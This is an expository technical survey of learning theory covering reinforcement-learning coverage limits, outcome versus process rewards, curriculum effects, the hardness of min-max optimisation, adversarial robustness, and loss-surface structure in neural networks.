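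They then gave Qwen3-1.7B partial credit, based on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn its output into the line. Its success rate rose to nearly 50%. But models already trained towards the line did worse with partial credit than with the all-or-nothing reward, probably because near misses also scored well.

A second test used a problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The task is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found the answer, 117, in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding the right answer raised this only to 10.2%. The success rate reached 92.2% when a second language model judged the attempts and gave credit for five intermediate results, with much larger rewards for later ones.

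Clay and colleagues conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour that is almost absent from the base model. The AIME result is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. The model already solved the problem once in about 26 attempts, and training and testing used the same problem, so the model did not have to learn anything general. The low starting success rate also cannot fully explain why the outcome reward did so poorly, since Qwen2-7B learned the film line from a slightly lower rate.

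A model trained to avoid the AIME answer never recovered it, even with partial credit. It did relearn many of the intermediate results, and its average reward rose to about 0.6.

### What theory says about coverage

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, distinguish the number of responses someone has to judge from the number the model has to generate. They measure coverage by comparing the base model with the ideal one. If the ideal model gives some response 10,000 times the probability that the base model does, the coverage coefficient is at least 10,000. The coefficient is roughly the number of samples the base model needs to produce a good response by chance.

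If training changes only a model's last layer, an algorithm can learn the model from a modest number of judgements even when coverage is poor, by carefully choosing which responses to submit for judgement. But unless it submits a large share of all possible responses, the number of samples it must generate is about equal to the coverage coefficient, up to limits set by the size of the model and the training objective.

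In the proof, a single hidden response earns a high reward. The algorithm can sample from the base model until that response appears, or try different weights until one setting makes the response likely. The number of attempts needed when trying weights grows exponentially with the number of adjustable weights.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs little computation and few judgements when coverage is good. It generates many responses but needs judgements only for those that differ in informative ways from the ones it already has. This is useful when judgements are hard to get, for instance when a person has to read each response.

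Many training runs also penalise the model for moving away from the base model, and this penalty can keep a rare behaviour rare even if the search works perfectly. If β is the strength of the penalty and R is the range of the rewards, the model that maximises the penalised objective raises the probability of any response by a factor of at most exp(R/β). With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000, so a response with a starting probability of one in a billion reaches at most about one in 45,000.

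### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved a sharper result about outcome and process rewards, also for models in which training changes only the last layer. Each prompt has one correct response of N tokens, each with k possible values. The theorem assumes that some weights give every correct next token a higher score than its alternatives by a margin γ.

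If the base model gives the correct response to a prompt a probability of α, policy gradient methods can make that response almost certain with a number of reward checks proportional to 1/α. This works well when α is one in a hundred. To make the error small over all prompts, training also has to deal with those on which the base model does worst, where α may be no better than random typing. In the worst case, the number of reward checks needed is about

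kᴺ/γ² with outcome rewards, and Nk/γ² with process rewards,

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that depends on the desired accuracy. With k = 2 and N = 20, kᴺ is about a million and Nk is 40, the same numbers as in the twenty-step example. With k = 32 and N = 128, Nk is 4,096 and kᴺ has 193 digits.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved that, for some base models and tasks, no learner that uses outcome rewards can avoid the exponential scaling. In the worst case, better pretraining does not avoid it either. With too few labelled examples, no pretraining method can guarantee a base model that does better on the hardest prompts than outputting random tokens. With enough examples, supervised training already reduces the error to the desired level, so reinforcement learning can add little.

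They illustrated this with an artificial task that had 32 groups of similar prompts, using k = 32 and N = 128. After supervised training, the model gave the correct response a probability below 10⁻¹² on four of the groups. Another 4,000 training steps with outcome rewards left those four at zero, while process rewards raised their average. Both kinds of reward worked on prompts that the base model already handled reasonably well.

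They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems, sampling 64 answers to each. Qwen3-8B did better at most levels of difficulty, but both models scored zero on the hardest problems. This is only weak support for the theorem, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about an even chance of failing 64 times in a row.

The theorem gives process rewards a large advantage, but it assumes a judge that can always tell whether the response so far is correct. Clay and colleagues note that process rewards have had mixed results in practice, and their own judge needed a list of intermediate results written for one problem.

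### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

These theorems bear on a dispute about language models that learn from automatically checked answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. Some researchers think this training only sharpens the base model, so that it more reliably gives answers it could already find, while others think it can also create new abilities.

The main evidence for sharpening uses a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is over 99%. Suppose that after training it has an 80% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. Its pass@1 has risen to 40%, but its pass@256 has fallen to 50%. The model is now much more useful to someone who wants one answer, although it can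 solve fewer problems.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew to tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

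A wrong argument can reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one valid solution. The results were the same for programs that must pass a set of tests, which are almost impossible to guess.

They also found that the base models gave high probability to the trained models' solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, did raise pass@k at every k. This fits the difference between the two gradients, since supervised training does not require the model to find a solution first.

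Training can improve a model's accuracy even when the rewards are random. Clay and colleagues trained two models on 100 mathematics prompts with random rewards. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose, while that of OLMo 3 on grade-school problems fell from 86% to about 32%. They explain that a model's most common responses receive the most rewards by chance, so training makes them more common, which helps only if those responses were already right. A higher score after reinforcement learning therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has learned something new.

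A weakness of the argument for sharpening is that "already in the base model" is a matter of degree. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so with enough attempts it would solve anything. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and treat up to about 1,000 attempts as realistic. By that standard, a behaviour that appears once in a million attempts is absent, and training that made it reliable would count as creating a new ability. In their experiments, this did not generally happen with open models of up to 32 billion parameters and the methods of early 2025. The experiments leave open whether larger training runs, better exploration or tasks with many rounds of interaction would change the result.

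Other studies report substantial gains beyond the base model. Huang and colleagues list four from 2025, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the same for training that uses a curriculum.

### Why easy problems matter

A model may become able to solve a hard problem by practising on easier ones. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task that a model can learn only with such practice. The input lists the links of two separate chains of n points in scrambled order, plus a starting point. The model writes down one point after another until it reaches the end of a chain, and earns a reward if that chain contains the starting point.

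At first the model has only a slight preference for moving forward along the links, and it sometimes jumps to the other chain. If it starts far from the end, it almost certainly jumps at least once, and after that it is equally likely to finish on either chain. It therefore earns the reward about half the time. Becoming a little better at moving forward barely changes this success rate, so the gradient is tiny even though successes are common. The same improvement changes the success rate noticeably when the model starts two steps from the end.

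Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that if a fixed share of the training problems start within a constant distance of the end, the model learns to move forward reliably in a time that grows like n², and then solves problems with any starting point. The proof also requires the remaining training problems to be hard, but experiments suggest this condition is unnecessary. If every training problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes for a time exponential in n.

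The theorem covers a very simple one-layer transformer, so the paper also reports training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. The reward depended on the final answer and its format. After training only on problems of difficulty 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems of that difficulty. It solved 96.2% after training on an even mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on a mixture that stopped at 10. Training on very easy problems alone did not work.

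Huang and colleagues analysed how progress passes from easy problems to harder ones. In their task, the model has to apply L operations in the right order. It already knows how to carry out each operation and only has to learn which one comes next. If Δ is, roughly, how much more likely the model is to take the right step than a random one, the gradient from problems with L steps is proportional to

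Δᴸ(1 − Δ)

The table gives this quantity for three lengths.

| Δ | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.0000005 | 4 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.012 | 0.000003 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

At Δ = 0.5, only the five-step problems provide a useful gradient. Training on them improves the same skill that longer problems need. When Δ reaches 0.9, the gradient from 20-step problems is about 25,000 times as large as before, and those problems can then push Δ high enough for 100-step problems to contribute. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, because it happens even when training mixes all the lengths at random. (In their model Δ is also lower for longer problems, so the real differences between lengths are larger than in the table.)

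The curriculum works well only if the gaps between difficulty levels are small. If the data contain only 5-step and 100-step problems, the gradient from the 5-step problems begins to fade before the 100-step problems provide much gradient. Huang and colleagues proved that large gaps cause long plateaus, followed by sudden jumps in accuracy. A model can therefore be making progress while its reward curve is flat, as also happens with the loss curve for sparse parity.

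They checked this with multiplication, letting the models write out their working but rewarding only the correct product. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained only on pairs of five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. They then trained it and a larger model on mixtures of lengths. When the lengths were closely spaced, such as every length from three to nine digits, the models learned them in order, and accuracy rose well above zero even on the longest. With wider gaps, such as three, six and nine digits, accuracy on the longest stayed at zero.

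So a model can learn from outcome rewards to solve problems that it could not learn to solve by training only on those problems. This is consistent with the base-model barrier, which is a worst-case result and allows for prompts whose answers have so little in common that progress on one does not help with another. In the chain and multiplication tasks, by contrast, the same procedure solves both short and long problems.

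Each side of the dispute is therefore right about some cases. New abilities are most likely when a hard problem is a longer version of problems the model can sometimes solve, and the training data include problems of the lengths in between. A process reward can help in a similar way if someone can judge the steps. Sharpening is more likely when the reward depends only on the final answer and the hard problems require something the model can't learn from the easier ones.

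This may be why Yue and colleagues saw so little evidence of new abilities. Their mathematics training problems varied in difficulty, so a shortage of easy ones is not an obvious explanation. But a hard competition problem is seldom just a longer version of an easy one. Huang and colleagues point out that it may need rarer skills or a different kind of reasoning, such as planning or search, and their theory does not cover those cases.

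## What changes when two models are trained against each other?

A single model usually trains on a fixed objective. When two models train against each other, each one's objective depends on the other's current weights, so progress by one can undo progress by the other. Gradient steps can then fail even on a problem with two variables and an obvious solution.

### Where gradient descent stops

Finding the best weights for a fixed network is NP-hard in the worst case, so theorists often settle for finding a stationary point, where the gradient is zero and no small change to the weights lowers the loss to first order. If the weights must stay within limits, a point on the boundary also counts as stationary when every direction that lowers the loss leads outside those limits. Gradient descent stops at stationary points, which can be minima, saddle points or maxima.

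Even stationary points can be hard to find. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, proved that finding one to high precision is complete for a class called PPAD ∩ PLS, even with only two variables, each between 0 and 1. As with NP-completeness, this puts the problem among the hardest in its class. Every problem in PPAD or PLS has a solution, and a computer can quickly check a proposed one. The two classes differ in why a solution must exist:

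- In PPAD, it is like the end of a path. The searcher knows where one path starts in an enormous graph and has a program that finds each point's neighbours. The path must end somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps.
- In PLS, it is a point where no allowed move lowers a cost. Each move lowers the cost, so the search cannot go on for ever, but it may also take exponentially many steps.

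PPAD ∩ PLS contains the problems that have both kinds of guarantee. Nobody has proved that the class is hard. But if we could efficiently solve every problem in it, then given any PPAD problem and any PLS problem, we could efficiently solve at least one of the two.

The theorem concerns exponentially small errors, but gradient descent is fast when a rougher answer is enough. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the gradient never changes by more than the weights do. While the gradient is longer than ε, a step with learning rate 1 lowers the loss by at least ε²/2, so there can be at most 2/ε² such steps. That limit is 20,000 steps for ε = 0.01, however many weights there are, but about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for 50 binary digits of precision (ε = 2⁻⁵⁰).

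An approximate stationary point may still be useless, since a network can be at one while doing no better than chance at computing the parity of many bits.

### The example f(x, y) = xy

In a min-max objective, one model tries to lower a quantity that the other tries to raise:

min_x max_y f(x, y)

Here x and y stand for the two models' weights. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), for example, a generator produces artificial data, such as images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator is trained to reduce the discriminator's success.

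The simplest example is f(x, y) = xy, where x and y are single numbers. The solution is x = y = 0, because neither player can then gain by changing its own number. If both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time, the updates are

x_new = x − ηy and y_new = y + ηx

With η = 0.1, the point (1, 0) moves to (1, 0.1), which is slightly further from the solution. Every step is at right angles to the line from the solution to the current point, and its length is η times the length of that line. By Pythagoras's theorem, each step multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + η²), or about 1.005. After 1,000 steps, the players are about 145 times as far from the solution as when they started. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it. With η = 0.01, the distance still grows by about 65% over 10,000 steps.

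Gradient descent on a single smooth loss cannot spiral outwards like this if its steps are small enough, because each step lowers the loss. In a min-max problem, no such quantity has to improve at every step.

### Methods that converge

Several changes to the updates prevent the spiral. The table shows the distance from the solution after 1,000 steps of size 0.1, starting from a distance of 1.

| Method | Distance after 1,000 steps |
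|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 145 |
| Alternating steps | about 1 |
| Average of all the points that alternating steps visit | 0.02 or less |
| Extragradient | 0.007 |
| Forward and backward steps | 0.007 |

With alternating steps, y moves only after x has moved, and the players circle the solution for ever at roughly the same distance, but their average position converges. Each update changes x by −0.1 times y, so the sum of all the y values is −10 times the total change in x. That change stays bounded, so the average of y shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. The same argument works for x. Gidel, Berard and colleagues proved this in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). They also showed that averaging does not make simultaneous steps converge, because the average spirals outwards too. The average of simultaneous steps does converge if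 x and y are kept within fixed limits.

The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient at the original point. From (1, 0), the trial step leads to (1, 0.1). The gradient there moves the players from (1, 0) to (0.99, 0.1), which is slightly closer to the solution. Each update needs two gradients, although a variant replaces one of them with the gradient from the previous trial step.

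Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, found that even plain gradient steps can converge if some go backwards. In the first step of each pair, x moves forwards and y backwards, and in the second they swap directions. When the objective is xy, the two steps together multiply both x and y by 1 − η², so they approach the solution even though each step alone can take them further away.

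These methods have guarantees when f is convex in x and concave in y, which means that its graph never curves downwards along x or upwards along y. The function xy meets this condition because its graph is a straight line along each variable. The objectives of deep networks generally don't meet it.

When the gradients come from random batches, the points that extragradient visits may never settle down, even on convex-concave problems like xy. Their average still converges, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T after T steps. Zheng, Li and So (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, make the final point converge too by adding a small penalty on large values of x and y. The final point's error shrinks like T^(−1/4), so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps, compared with 100 times for the average.

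For neural networks, the final point matters because averaging good networks can produce a bad one. Shugart and Altschuler call averaged GANs nonsensical.

### How hard is a local solution?

Without convexity and concavity, a min-max problem may have no solution. Suppose x and y lie between 0 and 1, and we choose x to minimise (x − y)² and y to maximise it. If x and y are equal, changing y increases (x − y)², and if they differ, setting x equal to y reduces it to zero, so no pair of values is a solution. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, proved that deciding whether even an approximate solution exists is NP-hard.

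They therefore studied local solutions, where neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. If δ is small enough compared with ε, a local solution always exists. In the (x − y)² example, any point with x = y is then a local solution, although the player choosing y could gain a lot from a larger move.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a local solution is PPAD-complete when the objective is smooth and linear constraints tie the players' choices together, for instance by requiring them to stay close. The problem is already this hard when 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error, is only polynomial in the number of variables. Gradient descent easily handles a single loss at that precision. They also proved, without relying on any unproved assumption, that a method that only evaluates the objective and its gradient can need exponentially many evaluations.

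The shared constraints were a serious limitation because, in most machine learning problems, one model's weights do not restrict what the other may do. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, simplified the proof by relying on the constraints even more.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem remains PPAD-hard without the shared constraints. Many hardness proofs for games make one player imitate the other, but in a min-max problem the imitated player then tries to escape. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead encode a logic circuit in the objective. Each point of the circuit has its own pair of variables, which represent 1 if they are far apart and 0 if they are close. At any local solution, either the circuit works correctly,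 which solves one PPAD-hard problem, or the variables at some point are close when they should be far apart, which gives a solution to another.

Later results in 2026 extended this in different directions:

- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, proved that any method that only evaluates f and its gradient needs exponentially many evaluations in the worst case, even with unlimited computation between them.
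- *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is PPAD-hard even if f is a sum of products of at most two variables and each variable appears in at most three terms.
- *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that approximate equilibria are PPAD-complete to find in games between two teams of two players. It leaves open whether a fixed, coarser accuracy would be easier to reach.
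- Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, showed that high precision is hard even when each player controls a single number. Any deterministic method that only evaluates f and its gradient needs on the order of 1/√ε evaluations, or about a million for ε = 10⁻¹².

These worst-case theorems rule out a general guarantee for training two networks against each other, but they do not show that any particular pair is hard to train. The exponential bound is also weaker than it sounds, because it has the form 2 raised to the power n^c, where n is the number of variables and c is a fixed constant that may be small. If c were 0.1, the bound for a million variables would be only about 16 evaluations.

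The problem is much easier when f is concave in y, because the opponent's best reply is then easy to find. Wu, Gu and Yang (2026) show in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* that the methods they study need about 1/ε³ gradient evaluations in this case, or 1/ε⁶ with noisy gradients. Existing methods essentially achieve these rates. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is about a thousand evaluations, or a million with noisy gradients.

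### Training against perturbed inputs

An image classifier can give a wrong answer after someone changes the pixels so slightly that a person would not notice. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by minimising the loss on the worst allowed perturbation δ of each image:

min_w average of max_δ loss(w; x + δ, label)

Here w is the list of weights, x is an image, and δ is the perturbation added to it. Typically, δ can change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. For each batch, training first takes several gradient steps on δ to find a perturbation that raises the loss, then one step on w to reduce the loss on the perturbed images.

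The attacker usually starts afresh on every batch, which may be why the training seldom spirals. If y is set to maximise xy over the values between −1 and 1 before each step of x, then xy equals |x|, and minimising |x| is an ordinary problem that gradient descent handles easily. For a deep network, however, the attacker's problem is not concave, and a few gradient steps may miss the worst perturbation.

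When a classifier is trained against an attacker, a low training loss can mean that the classifier is robust or that the attacker is weak. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) recounts that stronger attacks, often tailored to the defence, broke many proposed defences. Researchers now usually measure robustness with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

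Measured by accuracy on attacked images, adversarial training has made real progress. In 2018, the best defence was right less than half the time on perturbed images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models published up to 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is right on 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.28% of attacked ones, with perturbations limited to 8/255 per pixel.

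Training for robustness usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Compared with normally trained networks of the same or similar design, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points worse on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points worse on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. More data and larger models help, but *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90%, partly because some perturbed images also fooled people. A perfect score may therefore not be a sensible target.

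Better optimisation would not fix every failure. Continued adversarial training can lower the loss on attacked training images while making the model worse on new ones. For some simple classes of functions, no proper learner, meaning one that must choose a function from the class, can guarantee robustness. Choosing the function with the lowest adversarial training loss can therefore fail. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that an improper learner, which may go outside the class, needs no more examples for robust learning than for ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, when the guarantee has to hold for every distribution. Their method finds the best function on many random subsets of the data and combines the answers by voting. The result covers only the amount of data needed, and finding each function may still take too long.

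### Can robust learning be hard for every efficient algorithm?

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) considered four possible reasons why classifiers are easy to fool: no robust classifier exists, learning one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. They argued that computation could be the obstacle even when a robust classifier exists and learning one does not take too much data.

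In one constructed task, a simple linear rule classifies ordinary inputs correctly, and an efficient algorithm can learn it. A different rule withstands large perturbations, and a modest number of examples is enough to identify it. But no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn a rule that withstands even small perturbations. The robust rule depends on a few hidden directions in which the two classes have almost the same simple averages as random noise, so averages give as little information about the rule as they do for parity.

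Bubeck and colleagues expected the task to be hard for other algorithms too. They reasoned that the known ways around such bounds all involved linear equations over finite fields, whereas their inputs are real numbers. That argument is weaker now, because lattice algorithms can find some noiseless periodic targets on real-valued inputs that statistical query methods cannot.

Later constructions rest on cryptography instead. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses a standard cryptographic assumption to build a task that is hard to learn robustly, even though a classifier exists that tolerates perturbations about as large as the inputs. In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) based similar results on one-way functions or noisy parity. They call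 this a win-win because a task that resists efficient robust learning would provide new material for cryptography.

Limits on computation can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes a task where a classifier can withstand every efficient attacker, although an attacker with unlimited computation could fool it.

All these tasks are artificial, so they show that a computational barrier is possible, but not that image recognition has one. The rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2018 suggests that the original problem was at least partly due to a lack of good algorithms, models and data.

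### A good opponent or an equilibrium?

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Many uses of adversarial training do not need to reach one. For example, someone who wants realistic images keeps the generator and discards the discriminator, which only has to be good enough during training to reveal the generator's flaws.

GANs produced realistic images even though their training was unstable. Gidel and colleagues link this instability to the xy example, because a GAN with a linear generator and a linear discriminator reduces to a bilinear problem like xy. They used extrapolation and averaging to improve two standard measures of image quality on CIFAR-10 by 4–6% over an earlier method. Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest a deeper cause, which is that local solutions are computationally hard to find. But oscillation alone is not evidence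 for this, because simultaneous steps also fail on xy, which is trivial to solve.

In self-play, a model trains against copies of itself, and this can also cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, if a player favours rock, its copy learns to favour paper, and the first player then learns to favour scissors. Over a full cycle, the average is one third of each move, which is the equilibrium. Averaging works here because the expected score is linear in each player's probabilities. The score is not linear in a network's weights, so averaging those may not work, and training can instead draw opponents from a collection of earlier copies. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained this way.

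Self-play can produce very strong players without reaching an equilibrium. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, learned the board game Go entirely from self-play and won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. KataGo, a later self-play program, is stronger than any human. Yet in 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to exploit KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though it loses to human amateurs. At an equilibrium, no opponent could expect to win more than half of its games if it played each colour equally often.

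Such a weakness matters little to someone who wants a strong practice partner, but much more when the real opponent can search for weaknesses, as in computer security, or when people rely on one model to expose another's errors, as in debate between models. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tried to repair the weakness in Go programs with further adversarial training and a different network design. Some of the new programs resisted the original attack, but newly trained opponents beat all of them.

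## Why does training so often succeed despite the hardness theorems?

Gradient training produces networks that recognise images, write programs and play Go, even though fitting a network with a fixed architecture is NP-hard in the worst case. Worst-case hardness is consistent with these successes, but it does not explain why the targets people care about are so often easy to learn.

The kinds of network that succeed on practical tasks fail on large parities, so any explanation of their success that would apply to every target must be wrong or incomplete. Researchers have looked for better explanations in the shape of the loss, the structure of real tasks, and the effects of pretraining and improved algorithms.

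### Loss surfaces without bad minima

Training may succeed because the loss has no bad local minima where gradient descent could get stuck. Theorists call such a loss surface benign and have proved that some simple models have one.

A deep linear network is a stack of layers with no ReLU or similar function between them. It can compute only linear functions, but its loss is not convex, because the weights of different layers multiply each other. With one input, two layers and the target y = x, the output is w₁w₂x. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, the loss is

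½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

This loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1. The only other stationary point is w₁ = w₂ = 0, a saddle from which the loss falls if the weights move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that every local minimum is global in two-layer linear networks, and Kenji Kawaguchi later extended this to any depth.

Gradient methods can still be slow on a benign loss surface, because parts of it can be nearly flat. In a ten-layer version of the example, moving every weight from 0 to 0.1 lowers the loss by only about 10⁻¹⁰.

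Very wide networks are easy to train because each weight has to change only slightly to fit the training labels. The output is then almost a linear function of those changes, so the squared loss is almost convex and gradient descent can bring the training loss close to zero.

Neither result explains why practical targets are easy. A deep linear network cannot express parity, so it has no hard targets to compare with the easy ones. The result for very wide networks covers any labels, including parity labels, but only on the training examples. Abbe and Sandon's network, for example, learned its 1,000 training grids but did no better than guessing on new ones. Zhao points out that such theorems may explain why very wide networks converge without explaining how networks learn useful features.

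Furman and colleagues add that the puzzle cannot arise in kernel methods, which approximate very wide networks. A kernel method's prediction is a sum with one term per training example, so if a target needs exponentially many examples, the predictor also takes exponentially long to run. A small network, by contrast, can compute parity quickly.

### A benign surface that includes parity

Furman and colleagues therefore studied tree tensor networks, which can express parity and, under certain conditions, still have a benign loss surface. The nodes form a tree, and each node combines the outputs of the nodes below it. A node's output is linear in each input when the others stay fixed, just as xy is linear in x and in y.

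These nodes can act as logic gates. Let the pair (1, 0) stand for 0 and the pair (0, 1) stand for 1. A gate with two inputs has eight weights, one for each combination of two input values and an output value. In an AND gate, a weight is 1 if the output value is the AND of the two input values, and 0 otherwise. A tree of such gates can compute any logic formula that uses each input once. A tree that computes the parity of 32 inputs needs 31 gates and 248 weights.

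Furman and colleagues proved that, for every target the tree can express, a local minimum is also a global one if its weights have the minimum norm, meaning that no other weights compute the same function with a smaller sum of squares. This condition is fairly natural, because gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves it and a standard penalty on large weights pushes training towards it. Even without the condition, there is always a path from imperfect weights to a lower loss along which the loss never increases.

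All of this holds for parity, which gradient descent cannot learn in polynomial time. So bad local minima do not distinguish hard targets from easy ones in these networks.

### Flat saddles

Saddles may explain the difference. Furman and colleagues also proved that at every stationary point other than a global minimum, the network uses less than its full capacity. For instance, a connection that could carry two independent numbers may carry only one.

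For parity, one such point has every weight equal to ½. Furman and colleagues call it halfway learned, but the network there gives the answers 0 and 1 equal weight for every input, so it does no better than guessing. Within a small distance r of this point, the loss can fall by at most a constant times

r^(n/2 + 1)

The bound is so small because the output can correlate with the parity of the n inputs only if it depends on all of them together. At the saddle, the outputs of the n/2 bottom nodes and the top node don't depend on their inputs. All of these nodes have to change at once, and the improvement is proportional to the product of their changes. With 32 inputs and r = 0.1, the improvement is at most about 10⁻¹⁷, ignoring constants.

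For an easy target, such as one of the 32 inputs, only the five nodes between that input and the top would have to change, and by the same reasoning the loss could fall by about 10⁻⁵. Flatness therefore depends on the target, so it could help explain why some targets are harder than others.

The proof assistant Lean has checked the two main theorems, which concern minimum-norm local minima and where the other stationary points lie. The result about the parity saddle has a conventional proof. Furman and colleagues did not show that training from ordinary starting weights comes near this saddle, or that the saddle accounts for most of the delay. Their evidence that gradient descent fails on parity comes from Kearns's theorem about statistical queries, not from the shape of the loss surface. They conjecture that other hard targets produce similar saddles.

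For ordinary networks, the full explanation remains a conjecture. Some nonlinear networks have bad local minima, and Furman and colleagues show that bad minima can also appear when they relax conditions of their own result, such as the minimum norm, the squared loss or the tree-shaped design. A possible link between tree tensor networks and ordinary networks is a network whose neurons multiply pairs of weighted sums, since it is equivalent to a tree tensor network with an added operation that copies values.

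### Parts that correlate with the label

Real tasks may also be easier because a network can learn parts of them separately. Suppose a, b, c and d are random bits and the label is "(a and b) or (c and d)". The label is 1 for 7 of the 16 possible inputs, or about 44%. This rises to 62.5% when a is 1 and falls to 25% when a is 0. The intermediate result "a and b" is even more informative, because whenever it is true, the label is 1. If the label is instead the parity of the four bits, it is 1 half the time regardless of the value of a or the parity of a and b.

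Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, formalised this difference as a condition called local correlation, which requires every gate that affects the answer to predict the label noticeably better than a constant guess. They studied tree-shaped circuits with independent inputs and trained a network one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the inputs. This training finds a perfect network in polynomial time if the condition holds. Without local correlation, no gradient-based algorithm learns these circuits efficiently.

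This explanation passes the parity test, because it predicts failure when no part of the target correlates with the label. It also fits an experiment in the same paper, in which a network with 128 hidden neurons had to learn the parity of 5 bits out of 128. With uniform inputs, training failed completely. When each bit was 1 with probability 0.6, the network learned the task perfectly. The covariance between a hidden bit and the label is then only about 0.0015, but roughly 420,000 examples are enough to detect it. (The uniform task is probably slow rather than impossible, since SGD does learn smaller sparse parities if it runs for long enough.)

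The theorem assumes that the network's wiring copies the circuit's tree structure, so the designer must already know which parts to combine. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also proved that for every tree-shaped circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, there is an input distribution under which their algorithm recovers the circuit exactly. But they constructed those distributions to make this possible, and real data may look quite different.

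### Do natural data have this structure?

*Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) argues intuitively that combinations of local features explain the labels of images well, so a network with random weights is likely to compute something that already correlates slightly with the right answer. Training can then build on that correlation. The paper also suggests that the functions people want to learn from images and sounds correlate with one another. If so, the argument that gradient methods fail to learn parity does not carry over to these functions, because it relies on a huge family of uncorrelated targets. The paper presents these claims as beliefs about typical tasks and does not support them with measurements.

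Hierarchy is a related idea. *Deep Learning and Hierarchal Generative Models* (2016) uses artificial data with a hierarchical structure to separate deep learning from two simpler kinds of learning, shallow and local. The paper defines a shallow algorithm as one that uses only how often small groups of features occur with each label, and a local algorithm as one that labels each new item without using the other unlabelled items. The random hierarchy model, which uses an artificial grammar, supports a similar point about deep networks trained by gradient descent.

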